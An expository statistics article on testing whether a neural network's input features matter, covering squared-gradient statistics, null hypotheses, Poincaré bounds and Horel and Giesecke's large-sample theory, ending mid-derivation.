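# Gradient-based significance tests for the input features of neural networks

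## Gradients, feature importance and p-values

A gradient-based significance test uses the derivatives of a trained neural network to judge whether an input has a real relation to the quantity the network predicts. It combines two older practices. Machine-learning researchers rank inputs by how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in them, and statisticians compute p-values to judge whether a pattern in a sample could easily have arisen by chance. Combining the two is difficult because a trained network responds at least a little to almost every input, including inputs unrelated to the outcome.

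### Regression with a neural network

The setting is regression. An analyst has n samples, each consisting of an outcome Y, say the sale price of a house, and a list of features X, such as floor area, year of construction and month of sale. The usual model is

Y = f0(X) + ε.

The unobserved regression function f0 gives the true average of Y for each combination of feature values. The error ε has mean zero and is the part of the price that the features don't explain. The standard theory also assumes that ε is independent of the features.

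Linear regression fixes the shape of f0 in advance, as a weighted sum β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … with one coefficient per feature. A neural network leaves the shape open. The simplest kind, with one hidden layer, computes

f(x) = b₀ + Σₖ bₖ ψ(cₖ + aₖ·x),

where the sum runs over K "hidden units" and aₖ·x is short for aₖ₁x₁ + aₖ₂x₂ + …, a weighted sum of the features. Each hidden unit passes its weighted sum through the activation function ψ, often an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, and the network adds up the results. Training means choosing the numbers a, b and c. Software starts them at random values and adjusts them in small steps so that the squared gap between f(x) and the observed outcomes shrinks. The product is the fitted network fn, the subscript n marking that it came from n samples. With enough hidden units, functions of this form can approximate any continuous function on a bounded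 region as closely as one likes, which is the reason for treating fn as an estimate of f0 at all.

The partial derivative of f with respect to feature j, written ∂f/∂xⱼ, is the rate at which the output changes when xⱼ changes slightly and the other features stay put. In the linear model it is simply βⱼ, the same everywhere. For the network it works out to

∂f(x)/∂xⱼ = Σₖ bₖ aₖⱼ ψ′(cₖ + aₖ·x),

with ψ′ the slope of the activation function. This depends on x: an extra square metre may raise the predicted price of a small flat a good deal and that of a mansion hardly at all. Standard software produces these derivatives at little extra cost, since training already relies on closely related ones.

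To get one number per feature, an analyst can square the derivative at every sample and take the average. Squaring keeps a feature that pushes the output up in some places and down in others from cancelling itself out. The result is the gradient statistic,

(1/n) Σᵢ (∂fn(Xᵢ)/∂xⱼ)²,

and it serves well enough as a ranking of features by influence on the fitted network.

### Why a score is not a test

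If feature j is pure noise, such as a column of random numbers, the derivative of f0 with respect to it is zero everywhere, but the derivative of fn is not. For the sum above to vanish at every x, the weights aₖⱼ would all have to be zero or the terms would have to cancel exactly. A procedure that starts from random weights and stops after finitely many steps will practically never produce such weights. Better optimisation would not help much either, because in any finite sample the noise column is slightly correlated with the errors by chance, and using that correlation lowers the squared error that the network is trained to minimise.

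*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) describes a network trained on images in which a patch of uniform noise had replaced part of the picture. The patch could not help with classification, but the saliency map, which shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, was still non-zero there. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023), a synthetic benchmark, mixed a few informative features with a growing number of random decoys and concluded that neural-network-based methods for picking out the informative ones are "still far from being reliable".

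Fresh data helps with some importance measures, but gradients do not benefit in the same way. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) recommends using test data to compute scores based on prediction error, because noise features can look important on the training data. A gradient is a property of the fitted function, so a network that has learned a spurious slope keeps that slope at new data points. More generally, *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) classes gradient-based attribution as a description of a prediction function, with no reference to the distribution of the data.

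In *Towards Explainable AI*, Horel and Giesecke (2018) simulated an outcome from seven features, added an eighth that had no influence on it, and trained a one-hidden-layer network on 100,000 samples. The irrelevant feature received a gradient statistic of 4.20 × 10⁻⁶, which is negligible compared with the weakest relevant feature's score of about 0.01. But they could make this comparison only because they had written the data-generating formula and knew which feature was irrelevant. With real data, researchers don't know this in advance, so they need another way to decide how large a score must be to count as evidence.

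No fixed cut-off can separate signal from noise. If a length is recorded in metres instead of centimetres, the derivative grows a hundredfold and its square ten-thousandfold, although the lengths are the same. Analysts can remove this dependence on units by scaling every feature to the same spread. But the score of a noise feature still depends on the number of samples, the size of the errors and the flexibility of the network, so a score of 10⁻⁴ might be a clear signal in one study and noise in another.

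### What a test adds

The linear model has had an answer for about a century, in the t-test, and it supplies all the vocabulary. The analyst begins with a null hypothesis, a precise statement that the effect in question is absent; here, that βⱼ = 0. A test statistic then condenses the data into one number that tends to be extreme when the statement is false. The t-test divides the estimated coefficient by its standard error, which is an estimate of how much the coefficient would vary from one sample to the next:

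t = (estimate of βⱼ) / (standard error).

The test compares this ratio with its null distribution, the distribution of values it takes across repeated samples when the null hypothesis is true. If the errors are normally distributed, the null distribution is Student's t distribution, and in large samples about 95% of its values fall between −1.96 and 1.96. An analyst testing at the 5% level therefore rejects the null hypothesis when the ratio is outside that range.

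The hypothesis βⱼ = 0 does not specify the other coefficients or the variance of the errors. Statisticians call such unknowns nuisance parameters, and Nobel (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing*, gives the unknown variance as an example. Dividing the estimated coefficient by its standard error gives a t ratio whose distribution under the null hypothesis does not depend on these unknowns, so one published table serves every linear regression with normal errors. For a network, the null hypothesis leaves an entire function of the remaining features unspecified, and the raw gradient statistic has no denominator that removes its dependence on that function.

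The size of a test is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis, and it should not exceed the stated significance level. If the null hypothesis covers many possible situations, the size is the highest probability of rejection among them. The textbook chapter *Theory of Tests, p-Values, and Confidence Intervals* gives an example with ten trials and a null hypothesis that the chance of success is at most one half. Rejecting after eight or more successes gives a size of 0.0547, which is too high for a 5% test. The test must therefore reject only after nine or more, which gives a size of 0.0107. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. Power depends on how far the truth is from the null hypothesis, and researchers planning a study commonly aim for 80% or 90% power to detect an effect they would care about.

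A p-value reports the same comparison without fixing a level first. It is the probability, computed as if the null hypothesis were true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed; a t ratio of 2.5 in a large sample gives a p-value of about 0.012. Software will print a number between 0 and 1 for almost any procedure, so the number needs a standard to meet. A p-value is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true,

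P(p ≤ u) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1.

When the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time, and likewise for every other threshold. This must hold in every situation that the null hypothesis allows. A procedure that always returned p = 1 would be valid but would detect nothing, so any assessment has to consider power as well.

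*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true and does not measure the size or importance of an effect. With enough data, even a tiny effect can produce a small p-value. Networks usually train on a lot of data, so an input may have a valid, small p-value but too little influence to matter. A large p-value also does not establish that a feature is irrelevant.

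Horel and Giesecke ran t-tests on linear regressions fitted to 250 data sets from their simulation. The test detected the one feature with a straight-line effect every time. For the six features that acted through curves or through products with one another, it rejected the null hypothesis in only 5% to 10% of the data sets, hardly more often than for the pure-noise feature, at 4%. The first feature, for instance, entered the formula as a square and was spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the best straight line through its effect is flat. Because the t-test measures only the slopes of straight lines, it missed most of what drove the outcome. The network fitted the curves almost perfectly, but there were no ready-made critical values for testing the significance of its features.

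### Large samples in place of retraining

An analyst can estimate the missing null distribution by building many artificial data sets in which the feature does not matter, training a new network on each, and recording how large the gradient statistic gets. Other methods drop a feature and retrain to see how much worse the predictions become, which takes an additional network for every feature. Both approaches are reasonable for a model that trains in seconds, but they can require too much computation for a large network with hundreds of inputs.

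Asymptotic inference replaces the repetition with mathematics. It uses the behavior of a statistic as the number of samples n grows without limit, which is what "asymptotic" means. A statistic with a complicated distribution at any particular n may, once suitably rescaled, approach a simple distribution in the limit, and the analyst uses that limit as an approximation for the data at hand. Ordinary regression already relies on this kind of approximation. When the errors are not normal, the t ratio no longer follows Student's distribution exactly, but under mild conditions it still approaches the normal distribution as n grows, so people still use ±1.96.

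Asymptotic tests are attractive for neural networks mostly because they need less computation. The analyst trains the network once, computes the gradients, and compares the score with a distribution derived on paper. Horel and Giesecke give this as their reason for studying the limit instead of resampling, and add that the large data sets used to train networks make a large-sample approximation easier to justify. An asymptotically valid test does come closer to its stated size as the data accumulate, but the analyst can't tell from the definition how close it is at 1,000 samples or at 100,000. A flexible network with many inputs may need far more data than a regression with five coefficients before the limiting distribution is a useful approximation.

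*Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner* names the unknown limiting distributions of a network's parameter estimates as one of the main obstacles to testing. Part of the difficulty is that swapping two hidden units in the formula for f(x), along with their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged, so an individual weight has no single true value for its estimate to approach. In *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, the journal version of their earlier paper, Horel and Giesecke (2020) worked with the fitted function rather than its weights and derived a large-sample distribution for the gradient statistic of a one-hidden-layer network.

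### Who wants such a test

Much of the demand comes from finance, where Horel and Giesecke began. They point to the use of networks in risk management and asset pricing, and to regulators and investors who are reluctant to accept a model that nobody can explain. A lender may have to show which facts about an applicant its credit model relies on, and an insurer that sets premiums with a network may have to do much the same. In asset pricing, researchers search long lists of company characteristics for ones that predict returns, and investors can lose money by trusting a score that cannot separate signal from luck.

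Scientists tend to care less about the model than about the phenomenon it models. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has data on a disease outcome and several biomarkers, and wants to know which biomarkers carry information about the disease and whether a given one is still worth measuring once the others are known. They argue that many analysts who use importance scores want this kind of inference about a population, but that it is often unclear what the scores imply about it. They also cite a study in which practitioners chose among explanation methods largely on superficial grounds, such as year of publication or whether the output matched their prior intuition.

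Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026) observe in *AICO* that widely used importance measures typically come with no p-values or formal statistical guarantees. A gradient statistic on its own also lacks these. It ranks the inputs of one fitted network, and a lender or doctor who wants to draw conclusions about borrowers or patients in general needs to know when a gradient score comes with a valid p-value.

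## What hypothesis a zero gradient expresses

A valid p-value requires a null hypothesis that is either true or false of the population. Horel and Giesecke state theirs about the regression function f0, not the network that estimates it. They call feature j irrelevant if f0 has zero slope in that feature's direction wherever data occur. For a continuous feature such as floor area, this zero-gradient null is close to what people mean when they say that a feature doesn't matter. For a yes/no feature, or one that duplicates another, the null can have a different meaning or none.

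### The zero-gradient null in symbols

Horel and Giesecke write the null hypothesis as

λⱼ = ∫ (∂f0(x)/∂xⱼ)² dμ(x) = 0.

The analyst chooses the weight measure μ, which sets how much each region of feature values counts in the average. It can weight all regions equally, weight one region uniformly and exclude the rest, or follow the distribution of the features in the population. With population weights, λⱼ is the expected squared derivative E[(∂f0(X)/∂xⱼ)²]. The gradient statistic estimates λⱼ by replacing f0 with fn and averaging over the sample. *Scale-Insensitive Neural Network Significance Tests* (Fallahgoul, 2025) applies the same null hypothesis to deep networks and also uses population weights, so that effects count most where data are dense.

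A squared derivative is never negative, so if the derivative is continuous, the integral can be zero only if the derivative is zero everywhere that μ puts weight. Two measures that cover the same region give the same null hypothesis, even though they give different values of λⱼ when it is false. Changing the region does change the hypothesis. For example, an analyst who puts all the weight on flats under 60 square metres might test whether the year of construction matters for those flats. That null hypothesis could be true even if the year matters a great deal for large houses. Putting weight on combinations of features that never occur would be pointless, because f0(x) is the average outcome at x and the population has no outcomes there. Horel and Giesecke avoid this problem by assuming that the features have a positive density throughout a box.

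Squaring the derivative keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling. Absolute values would too, but they have a corner at zero, where the null hypothesis places the derivative, and the large-sample derivation needs a function that is smooth there. Squaring also separates large effects from small ones more sharply. For a linear f0 with population weights, λⱼ is βⱼ², so the zero-gradient null reduces to the null hypothesis of the ordinary t-test, βⱼ = 0.

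The definition also requires that integrating the derivative of f0 recovers its changes in value. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, mention the Cantor function, which climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero at almost every point. Horel and Giesecke exclude such functions by assuming a continuous derivative. Fallahgoul assumes only that f0 has weak derivatives, which permits kinks but still excludes the Cantor function.

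### Slopes of the network, and slopes that cancel

Checking whether the fitted network itself has zero gradient needs no statistics, because anyone who has the network can compute its derivatives, and the answer is practically always no. A further objection to making a fitted model the object of inference is that an importance measure defined through it is random, as Zhang and Janson (2020) point out in *Floodgate*. Two teams that run identical analyses on independent samples from one population would draw conclusions about different quantities, whereas with a hypothesis about f0 they would both be testing the same thing.

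Another candidate is that the signed average derivative, E[∂f0(X)/∂xⱼ], is zero. This must hold if the derivative is zero everywhere, but it can also hold when the feature matters. Horel and Giesecke's simulation shows how often. They generated the outcome as

Y = 8 + X₁² + X₂X₃ + cos(X₄) + exp(X₅X₆) + 0.1X₇ + ε,

with eight independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. X₈ does not appear in the formula. The slope in X₁ is 2x₁, which averages to zero over the interval. The slope in X₂ is x₃, which also averages to zero, and the slopes of the cosine and exponential terms cancel by symmetry. Only X₇ has a non-zero signed average, 0.1.

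The linear t-test missed the other features for the same reason, because a linear coefficient also measures only a net upward or downward trend. For a standard normal feature independent of the others, the signed average equals the linear coefficient. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) uses integration by parts to show that the average derivative then equals the covariance between the feature and the function. Inference for a signed average is an easier and older problem than inference for λⱼ, but a signed average of zero would not justify dropping X₁ from the model.

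### The cost of withholding a feature

Many analysts would judge a feature by how much it helps prediction. Imagine a forecaster who knows the population exactly and has nothing to learn from data. With all the features, the forecast with the smallest mean squared error is f0(X). Without feature j, it is E[Y | X₋ⱼ], the average outcome given the remaining features X₋ⱼ. The removal effect is the resulting rise in error:

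E[(Y − E[Y | X₋ⱼ])²] − E[(Y − f0(X))²] = E[Var(f0(X) | X₋ⱼ)].

The right-hand side is the variance of f0 when the other features are held fixed and feature j varies as it does among cases that share those values, averaged over the population. Zhang and Janson give an equivalent form, half the expected squared difference in f0 between two cases that agree on the other features and have independently drawn values of feature j. In the house example, this means comparing the average prices of pairs of houses that match on every recorded feature except the year of construction.

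The removal effect is zero exactly when E[Y | X] = E[Y | X₋ⱼ] with probability one, a condition called conditional mean independence. Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence*, argue that it is often a more targeted hypothesis for regression than full conditional independence, though statisticians have studied it much less.

### Two rankings of the same features

In the simulation, the squared slope in X₁ is 4x₁². Since x₁² averages 1/3, the mean squared derivative is 4/3. The removal effect of X₁ is the variance of X₁², which is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45. For X₂, the squared slope is x₃², so the mean squared derivative is 1/3. With x₃ held fixed, the product X₂x₃ has variance x₃²/3, and averaging this over x₃ gives a removal effect of 1/9. X₇ has a constant slope of 0.1, so its mean squared derivative is 0.01 and its removal effect is a third of that.

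The table lists the exact values beside Horel and Giesecke's estimates. The estimates in their gradient column come from a single trained network, and the estimates of the removal effect in their leave-one-out column come from retraining without the feature. The exact values for X₃ and X₆ are the same as those for X₂ and X₅, respectively.

| Feature | Term in f0 | Mean squared derivative, exact | Gradient statistic | Removal effect, exact | Leave-one-out estimate |
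|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁² | 1.333 | 1.31 | 0.0889 | 0.0894 |
| X₂ | X₂X₃ | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| X₄ | cos(X₄) | 0.273 | 0.267 | 0.0193 | 0.0209 |
| X₅ | exp(X₅X₆) | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| X₇ | 0.1X₇ | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0033 | 0.0035 |
| X₈ | none | 0 | 0.0000042 | 0 | 0.0000035 |

The estimates are close to the exact values, so poor training does not explain the disagreement between the two rankings. X₁ ranks first by a wide margin on mean squared derivative but fifth on removal effect, behind X₅, X₆, X₂ and X₃. The square is steep near the ends of the interval, where its slope reaches 2 in magnitude, but its value only varies between 0 and 1. The features that act in pairs gain from the removal measure for a different reason, because a forecaster without X₂ cannot use X₃ either, and so loses the contribution of the whole product.

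The disagreement can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that f0 also contained a ripple in X₈, 0.01·sin(100πX₈), which completes a hundred cycles between −1 and 1 and changes the output by at most 0.01. Its mean squared derivative would be about 4.9, more than three times that of X₁, but its removal effect would be only 0.00005, less than a sixtieth of that of X₇. Increasing the ripple's frequency makes it steeper without changing its height, and the removal effect depends only on the height.

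Recoding a feature can also change its derivatives, and not only when the recoding is a change of units. Zhang and Janson note that the removal effect stays the same under any one-to-one recoding, since the recoded feature carries the same information. Roustant and colleagues take f = x₁ + x₂ with independent standard normal features, so that each mean squared derivative is 1. When they replace each feature by its percentile rank, the total variance and each feature's share of it stay the same, but the mean squared derivatives become infinite, because near the extremes a tiny change in rank corresponds to a huge change in the original value.

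### From small gradients to small removal effects

The two measures rank features differently, but the same features score zero on both, at least under Horel and Giesecke's conditions. If the derivative is zero throughout a box, f0 is constant along every line on which only xⱼ changes, so withholding the feature does not make predictions worse. Conversely, if withholding it does not make predictions worse, f0 must be constant along almost all of those lines and, by continuity, along the rest. The zero-gradient null is therefore the same hypothesis as conditional mean independence when f0 is continuously differentiable and the density is positive throughout the box, even if the features are correlated.

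A numerical version of this link comes from engineering. Engineers often have a slow computer simulation with many inputs and want to know which inputs they can fix at a standard value. They would like to use the "total Sobol index", the removal effect divided by the total variance of the output, but it takes many runs to estimate. The mean squared derivative is usually cheaper, and a Poincaré inequality connects the two. For a single variable X and any suitable function g, the inequality states that

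Var(g(X)) ≤ C · E[g′(X)²],

where the constant C depends on the distribution of X but not on g. A function with small slopes cannot stray far from its average.

To apply it to several independent features, fix all of them except feature j. This leaves a function of xⱼ alone, and the inequality bounds its variance. Averaging over the values of the fixed features gives

removal effect of feature j ≤ C · λⱼ.

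Kucherenko and Iooss list the smallest possible constant C for common distributions. For a uniform feature on an interval from a to b, C is (b − a)²/π², and for a normal feature it is the variance. In the simulation C is therefore 4/π², or about 0.405. The bound on the removal effect is 0.0041 for X₇, where the true effect is 0.0033, and 0.135 for X₂, where the true effect is 0.111. For X₁ the bound is 0.54, about six times the true effect of 0.089.

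A small λⱼ guarantees a small removal effect, but a large λⱼ does not guarantee a large one, as the ripple shows. Kucherenko and Iooss therefore recommend derivative measures mainly for discarding inputs and warn that the rankings can be very different when the model is highly non-linear. Roustant and colleagues suggest 5% of the total variance as a possible cut-off. An engineer using that cut-off would discard X₇, whose bound is about 1% of the variance, although its effect is real and a good significance test should find it. The engineer can also evaluate the function at will and without noise, whereas an analyst with a trained network has only an estimate of f0.

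The choice of weights can bring the two measures closer together. Kucherenko and Iooss give a second bound that puts less weight on slopes near the ends of the interval. On the interval from −1 to 1, it multiplies the squared derivative by (1 − xⱼ²)/2 before averaging. This bound equals the removal effects of X₇ and X₂, because f0 is a straight line in each of them when the others are fixed. For X₁ the bound falls from 0.54 to 0.27, which is still three times the removal effect. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, work out such weights more generally. Each weighting makes the bound exact for one curve, and the bound is tight when the feature's own effect is close to that curve. They also construct weights from an estimate of the effect, provided that it only rises or only falls. In a gradient test, using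 these weights would amount to another choice of μ. The weights would not change the null hypothesis, because they are positive everywhere inside the interval, but they would change which departures from it count most.

Published bounds of this type mostly assume independent features. The argument also works for dependent features if C is large enough for the conditional distribution of feature j at every fixed setting of the others. For two standard normal features with correlation ρ, each has variance 1 − ρ² given the other, so the removal effect is at most (1 − ρ²)λⱼ. If f0(x) = x₁ and ρ = 0.99, the mean squared derivative for x₁ is 1, but the removal effect is only about 0.02 because x₂ nearly determines x₁. Both nulls are false, but the gradient doesn't show that predictions could be almost as accurate without x₁.

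### Copies, categories and gaps

When one feature is an exact copy of another, their correlation is 1 and the zero-gradient null is not well defined. Suppose a data set records floor area twice, so that x₁ = x₂ in every row, and the average price equals the area in suitable units. Then f0 can be written as x₁, as x₂, as their average, or as 3x₁ − 2x₂. These formulas agree on every house that could exist, but their derivatives with respect to x₁ are 1, 0, 1/2 and 3. The population does not determine which is right, so "the derivative with respect to x₁ is zero" is neither true nor false. The removal effect is still well defined. It is zero for each copy, because the other copy carries the same information, and becomes large only if the analyst withholds both. *Nonparametric Sparsity and Regularization* (Rosasco, Villa and colleagues, 2012), which uses derivatives to select variables, avoids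 the problem by requiring the possible feature values to fill out a region with an interior. Horel and Giesecke's assumption of a positive density has the same effect. A network trained on both copies will still have some gradient for each, and how it divides the slope between them depends partly on the random starting weights.

The definition of f0 has a similar gap for a binary feature. If x is 1 for houses with a garage and 0 for the rest, f0 has values only at 0 and 1, so it has no derivative in x. The network has one because its formula accepts any number, but that derivative depends on how the network joins the two points. A straight line that rises by 1 has slope 1 at both ends. A single hidden unit that computes ψ(20(x − 0.5)), with ψ the logistic sigmoid, rises by almost exactly the same amount and fits the data equally well, but its slope is only about 0.0009 at each end. Its squared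 slope is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than the score of the pure-noise feature X₈ in the simulation.

For binary features, the natural replacement for a derivative is the difference f0(1, x₋ⱼ) − f0(0, x₋ⱼ), which the removal effect already uses. If half of all houses have a garage, regardless of their other features, and a garage always adds 1 to the price, the removal effect is 1/4. Derivatives are also unsuitable for categories with more levels and for counts such as the month of sale.

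Even a continuous feature can have a zero gradient wherever data occur and still predict the outcome, if its values form separate clusters. Rosasco and colleagues give an example in which x is uniform on two intervals, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and the outcome is −1 on the left interval and 1 on the right. The regression function is flat on both intervals, so λⱼ = 0 and the zero-gradient null is true. Yet x fully determines the outcome, and withholding it would raise the mean squared error from 0 to 1. The function changes only in the gap between the intervals, where the weight measure is zero. For the same reason, Roustant and colleagues note that a uniform distribution on two separated intervals has no finite Poincaré constant.

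Rosasco and colleagues propose to restrict f0 to functions that cannot be flat on one interval without being flat everywhere, such as polynomials. A zero gradient then does imply that the feature is irrelevant, but the restriction helps little in practice. A smooth function from such a class can still rise steeply inside the gap and be so nearly flat on both clusters that no realistic sample would reveal its slope. A few observations in the gap also help little, since λⱼ then gives the steep part very little weight. A laboratory value that is low in healthy patients and high in sick ones, with few patients in between, could therefore be an excellent predictor with a negligible gradient score.

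### Effects on the spread, and effects that are not causal

Conditional independence is a stronger hypothesis than any of these. It states that, given the other features, the whole distribution of Y, not only its mean, does not depend on feature j. *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks* (2025) also calls it the stronger null hypothesis, compared with conditional mean independence, under which adding the feature does not improve prediction as measured by mean squared error.

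Suppose that a company characteristic does not affect average stock returns but makes returns more volatile. The derivative of f0 with respect to the characteristic and the removal effect are both zero, so a gradient test should not reject. Conditional independence is still false, and an investor estimating how much she might lose would want the characteristic in her model. A regression of squared returns on the same features could reveal this dependence, because the mean of the squared return changes with the characteristic.

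In the usual regression model, conditional independence and conditional mean independence are the same hypothesis, because the error is independent of the features and a feature can affect the outcome only through f0. The volatile stock violates the assumption of independent error. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* that the two hypotheses also coincide for a yes/no outcome, since its mean is the probability of a yes, which determines the whole distribution. They add that any valid test of conditional mean independence is also a valid test of conditional independence. If a feature does not affect the full distribution, it does not affect the mean either, so the test will reject no more often than its level allows.

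None of these hypotheses is about causes. People with tobacco-stained fingers get lung cancer more often, so in a data set that does not record smoking, f0 rises with the amount of staining. A test that rejects the zero-gradient null is correct, but removing the stains would not prevent any cancer. According to Lundborg and colleagues, conditional mean dependence on a binary treatment has a causal meaning if the other features include every confounder and some standard assumptions hold. It is then equivalent to the existence of a subgroup in which the treatment changes the average outcome. The choice of features can also hide a cause. If smoking raised the risk only through damage to the lungs, and the data included a perfect measurement of that damage, the derivative with respect to smoking would be zero.

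## The squared-gradient statistic and its large-sample distribution

To test the zero-gradient null, an analyst needs to know how much slope the errors alone are likely to produce in the fitted function. An analyst can work this out in a few lines of algebra for a curve with two coefficients. Horel and Giesecke need much more mathematics for a network that grows with the sample, but the logic is similar.

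### A curve with two coefficients

Suppose there is one feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true regression function is flat. The outcome is then a constant plus an error with variance σ². An analyst who doesn't know this fits

f(x) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x²

by least squares. The derivative of the fitted curve is b₁ + 2b₂x, and its square is b₁² + 4b₁b₂x + 4b₂²x². Since x averages zero and x² averages 1/3, the gradient statistic in a large sample is close to

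b₁² + (4/3)b₂².

Both true coefficients are zero, so the statistic depends only on the estimation errors. Because x and x² are uncorrelated here, the variance of each estimate is approximately σ²/(nv), where v is the variance of its term. Since v is 1/3 for x and 4/45 for x², the estimates of b₁ and b₂ have approximate variances 3σ²/n and 45σ²/(4n), respectively. In large samples the two estimates are approximately normal and independent.

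The square of a standard normal variable has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, written χ²₁, whose mean is 1 and whose 95% point is 3.84. So b₁² behaves like 3σ²/n times a χ²₁ variable. The other term, (4/3)b₂², behaves like (4/3) × 45σ²/(4n) = 15σ²/n times a second, independent one. Adding them gives

n × (gradient statistic) / σ² → 3χ²₁ + 15χ²₁.

This weighted sum, called a mixture of chi-squares, has mean 18 and a 95% point near 61. With 1,000 samples and an error variance σ² of 1, a 5% test rejects when the gradient statistic exceeds about 0.061. The only unknown is σ², which the analyst can estimate from the residuals.

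The weights differ because differentiation amplifies the error in the quadratic term more than the error in the linear term. The fitted curve's mean squared distance from its own average is b₁²/3 + 4b₂²/45, and each part is σ²/n times a χ²₁ variable, so the two parts have equal weight before differentiation. A parabola is steeper than a straight line with the same mean squared distance from its average, so using the mean squared derivative instead multiplies the line's part by 3 and the parabola's by 15.

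Higher powers of x make this more pronounced. From the cubic onwards the slopes of different terms overlap, so the weights come from a small matrix calculation, but the pattern is clear:

| Highest power in the fitted curve | Weights on the χ²₁ variables | Mean of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 3 |
| x² | 3, 15 | 18 |
| x³ | 2.5, 15, 42.5 | 60 |
| x⁴ | 2.5, 9.9, 42.5, 95.1 | 150 |

For a polynomial of degree K the mean is K(K + 1)²(K + 2)/4, which is 3,630 at degree ten. Most of the null distribution then comes from the wiggliest terms in the fit, even if the effect of interest is a gentle slope. This reduces the test's power even for the two-coefficient curve, where a straight-line effect must be about twice as steep to have a 50% chance of detection as it would with an ordinary t-test on b₁.

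### Letting the model grow

The algebra worked because the curve had a fixed number of coefficients and could represent the true function exactly. A polynomial of degree two, or a network with five hidden units, can't represent every possible f0. An analyst who doesn't want to assume a shape must use a more flexible model as the sample grows.

Allowing unlimited flexibility from the start would not work either, because a flexible enough function can pass through every observation and reproduce all the errors. Chen (2007), in *Large Sample Sieve Estimation of Semi-Nonparametric Models*, explains that optimising over an infinite-dimensional space can produce an estimator that converges very slowly or not at all. The method of sieves avoids this by optimising over a simpler family of functions at each sample size n. The family grows with n, so that its members eventually come arbitrarily close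 to any function in the full space. A polynomial whose degree rises slowly with n is a sieve estimator, and so is a network whose number of hidden units rises slowly with n, which is how Horel and Giesecke treat fn.

Their family at sample size n consists of networks with one hidden layer, a sigmoid activation function and Kₙ hidden units. The weights are bounded. The sizes of the output weights must add up to no more than a constant c, and the sizes of the weights entering any one hidden unit to no more than another constant:

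Σₖ |bₖ| ≤ c and, for every k, Σᵢ |aₖᵢ| ≤ c̃,

where the sums include the constant terms b₀ and cₖ of the network formula.

The bound on the output weights limits how varied the family can be. Statisticians measure this variety by counting the functions needed to have one close to every member of the family. For one hidden layer of sigmoids with bounded output weights, this count grows slowly enough for the proof, however many units there are. Horel and Giesecke use a single hidden layer because the best bounds they knew for deeper networks were too weak.

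### A limit on roughness

The full space that the sieve fills also needs a boundary. Horel and Giesecke assume that f0 is neither too large nor too rough, and they measure both with a Sobolev norm. To compute it, one takes the function and all its partial derivatives up to some order s, averages the square of each over the distribution of the features, adds the averages and takes the square root:

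‖f‖ = √( Σ E[(∂^α f(X))²] ),

where the sum runs over every partial derivative ∂^α of order 0 to s. The required order depends on the number of features d: it is s = ⌊d/2⌋ + 2, with ⌊d/2⌋ meaning d/2 rounded down. The assumption is that ‖f0‖ ≤ B for some constant B. The functions that satisfy it form a Sobolev ball, written Θ, with B as its radius.

With one feature, the norm involves the function, its slope and its second derivative. For f(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the mean squares of these are 1/5, 4/3 and 4, so the norm is about 2.35. The earlier ripple, 0.01·sin(100πx), has a norm of about 700, nearly all of it from the second derivative. A moderate B therefore excludes functions that are tiny but extremely steep. With eight features, as in Horel and Giesecke's simulation, the norm involves derivatives up to order six, and the sum has 3,003 terms.

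### How fast the network converges

In the two-coefficient example, the errors in the estimates shrank in proportion to 1/√n. A sieve estimator usually converges more slowly because it has two sources of error. The network must be large enough to approximate f0 well, but a larger network also fits more of the noise. In a general theorem given by Chen, the larger of the two errors determines the rate of convergence, so the best rate comes from making them about equal.

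For networks with K sigmoid units and a suitable class of smooth functions, the approximation error is of order K^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)). The error from noise is of order √(K log n / n). Setting them equal gives a network size of about (n/log n)^(d/(2d+1)), apart from a constant factor. Putting that size back into either expression gives a typical error of order 1/rₙ, with

rₙ = (n / log n)^((d+1) / (2(2d+1))).

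Horel and Giesecke take this rate from Chen and Shen's *Sieve Extremum Estimates for Weakly Dependent Data* (1998), which derived convergence rates for networks, splines and wavelets fitted to time series. Shen, Jiang and colleagues obtain the same rate by a different argument in *Asymptotic properties of neural network sieve estimators* (2023), treating the feature values as fixed. They also note that Chen and Halbert White published a faster rate in 1999.

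The simulation had n = 100,000 and d = 8, so n/log n is about 8,686 (using the natural logarithm) and the exponent is 9/34. This gives rₙ ≈ 11 and rₙ² ≈ 122. For a model with a fixed number of coefficients, the corresponding figures would be √n ≈ 316 and n = 100,000. Doubling rₙ from this point would take about 17 times as many samples, while doubling √n would take four times as many.

The network converges more slowly as the number of features d grows, but the exponent falls only towards 1/4, so at this sample size rₙ never drops below about 9.7. Shen and colleagues contrast this with methods that average over nearby observations, which deteriorate much more as features are added.

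### The limit of the fitted network

A rate tells the analyst how large the error fn − f0 typically is, but a test needs its distribution. Horel and Giesecke magnify the error by rₙ so that it does not vanish, and study

hₙ = rₙ(fn − f0).

To see what determines hₙ, compare the true function f0 with a nearby candidate f0 + h/rₙ, where h is any function in the Sobolev ball. For a single observation, moving from f0 to the candidate reduces the squared error by

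2h(X)ε/rₙ − h(X)²/rₙ².

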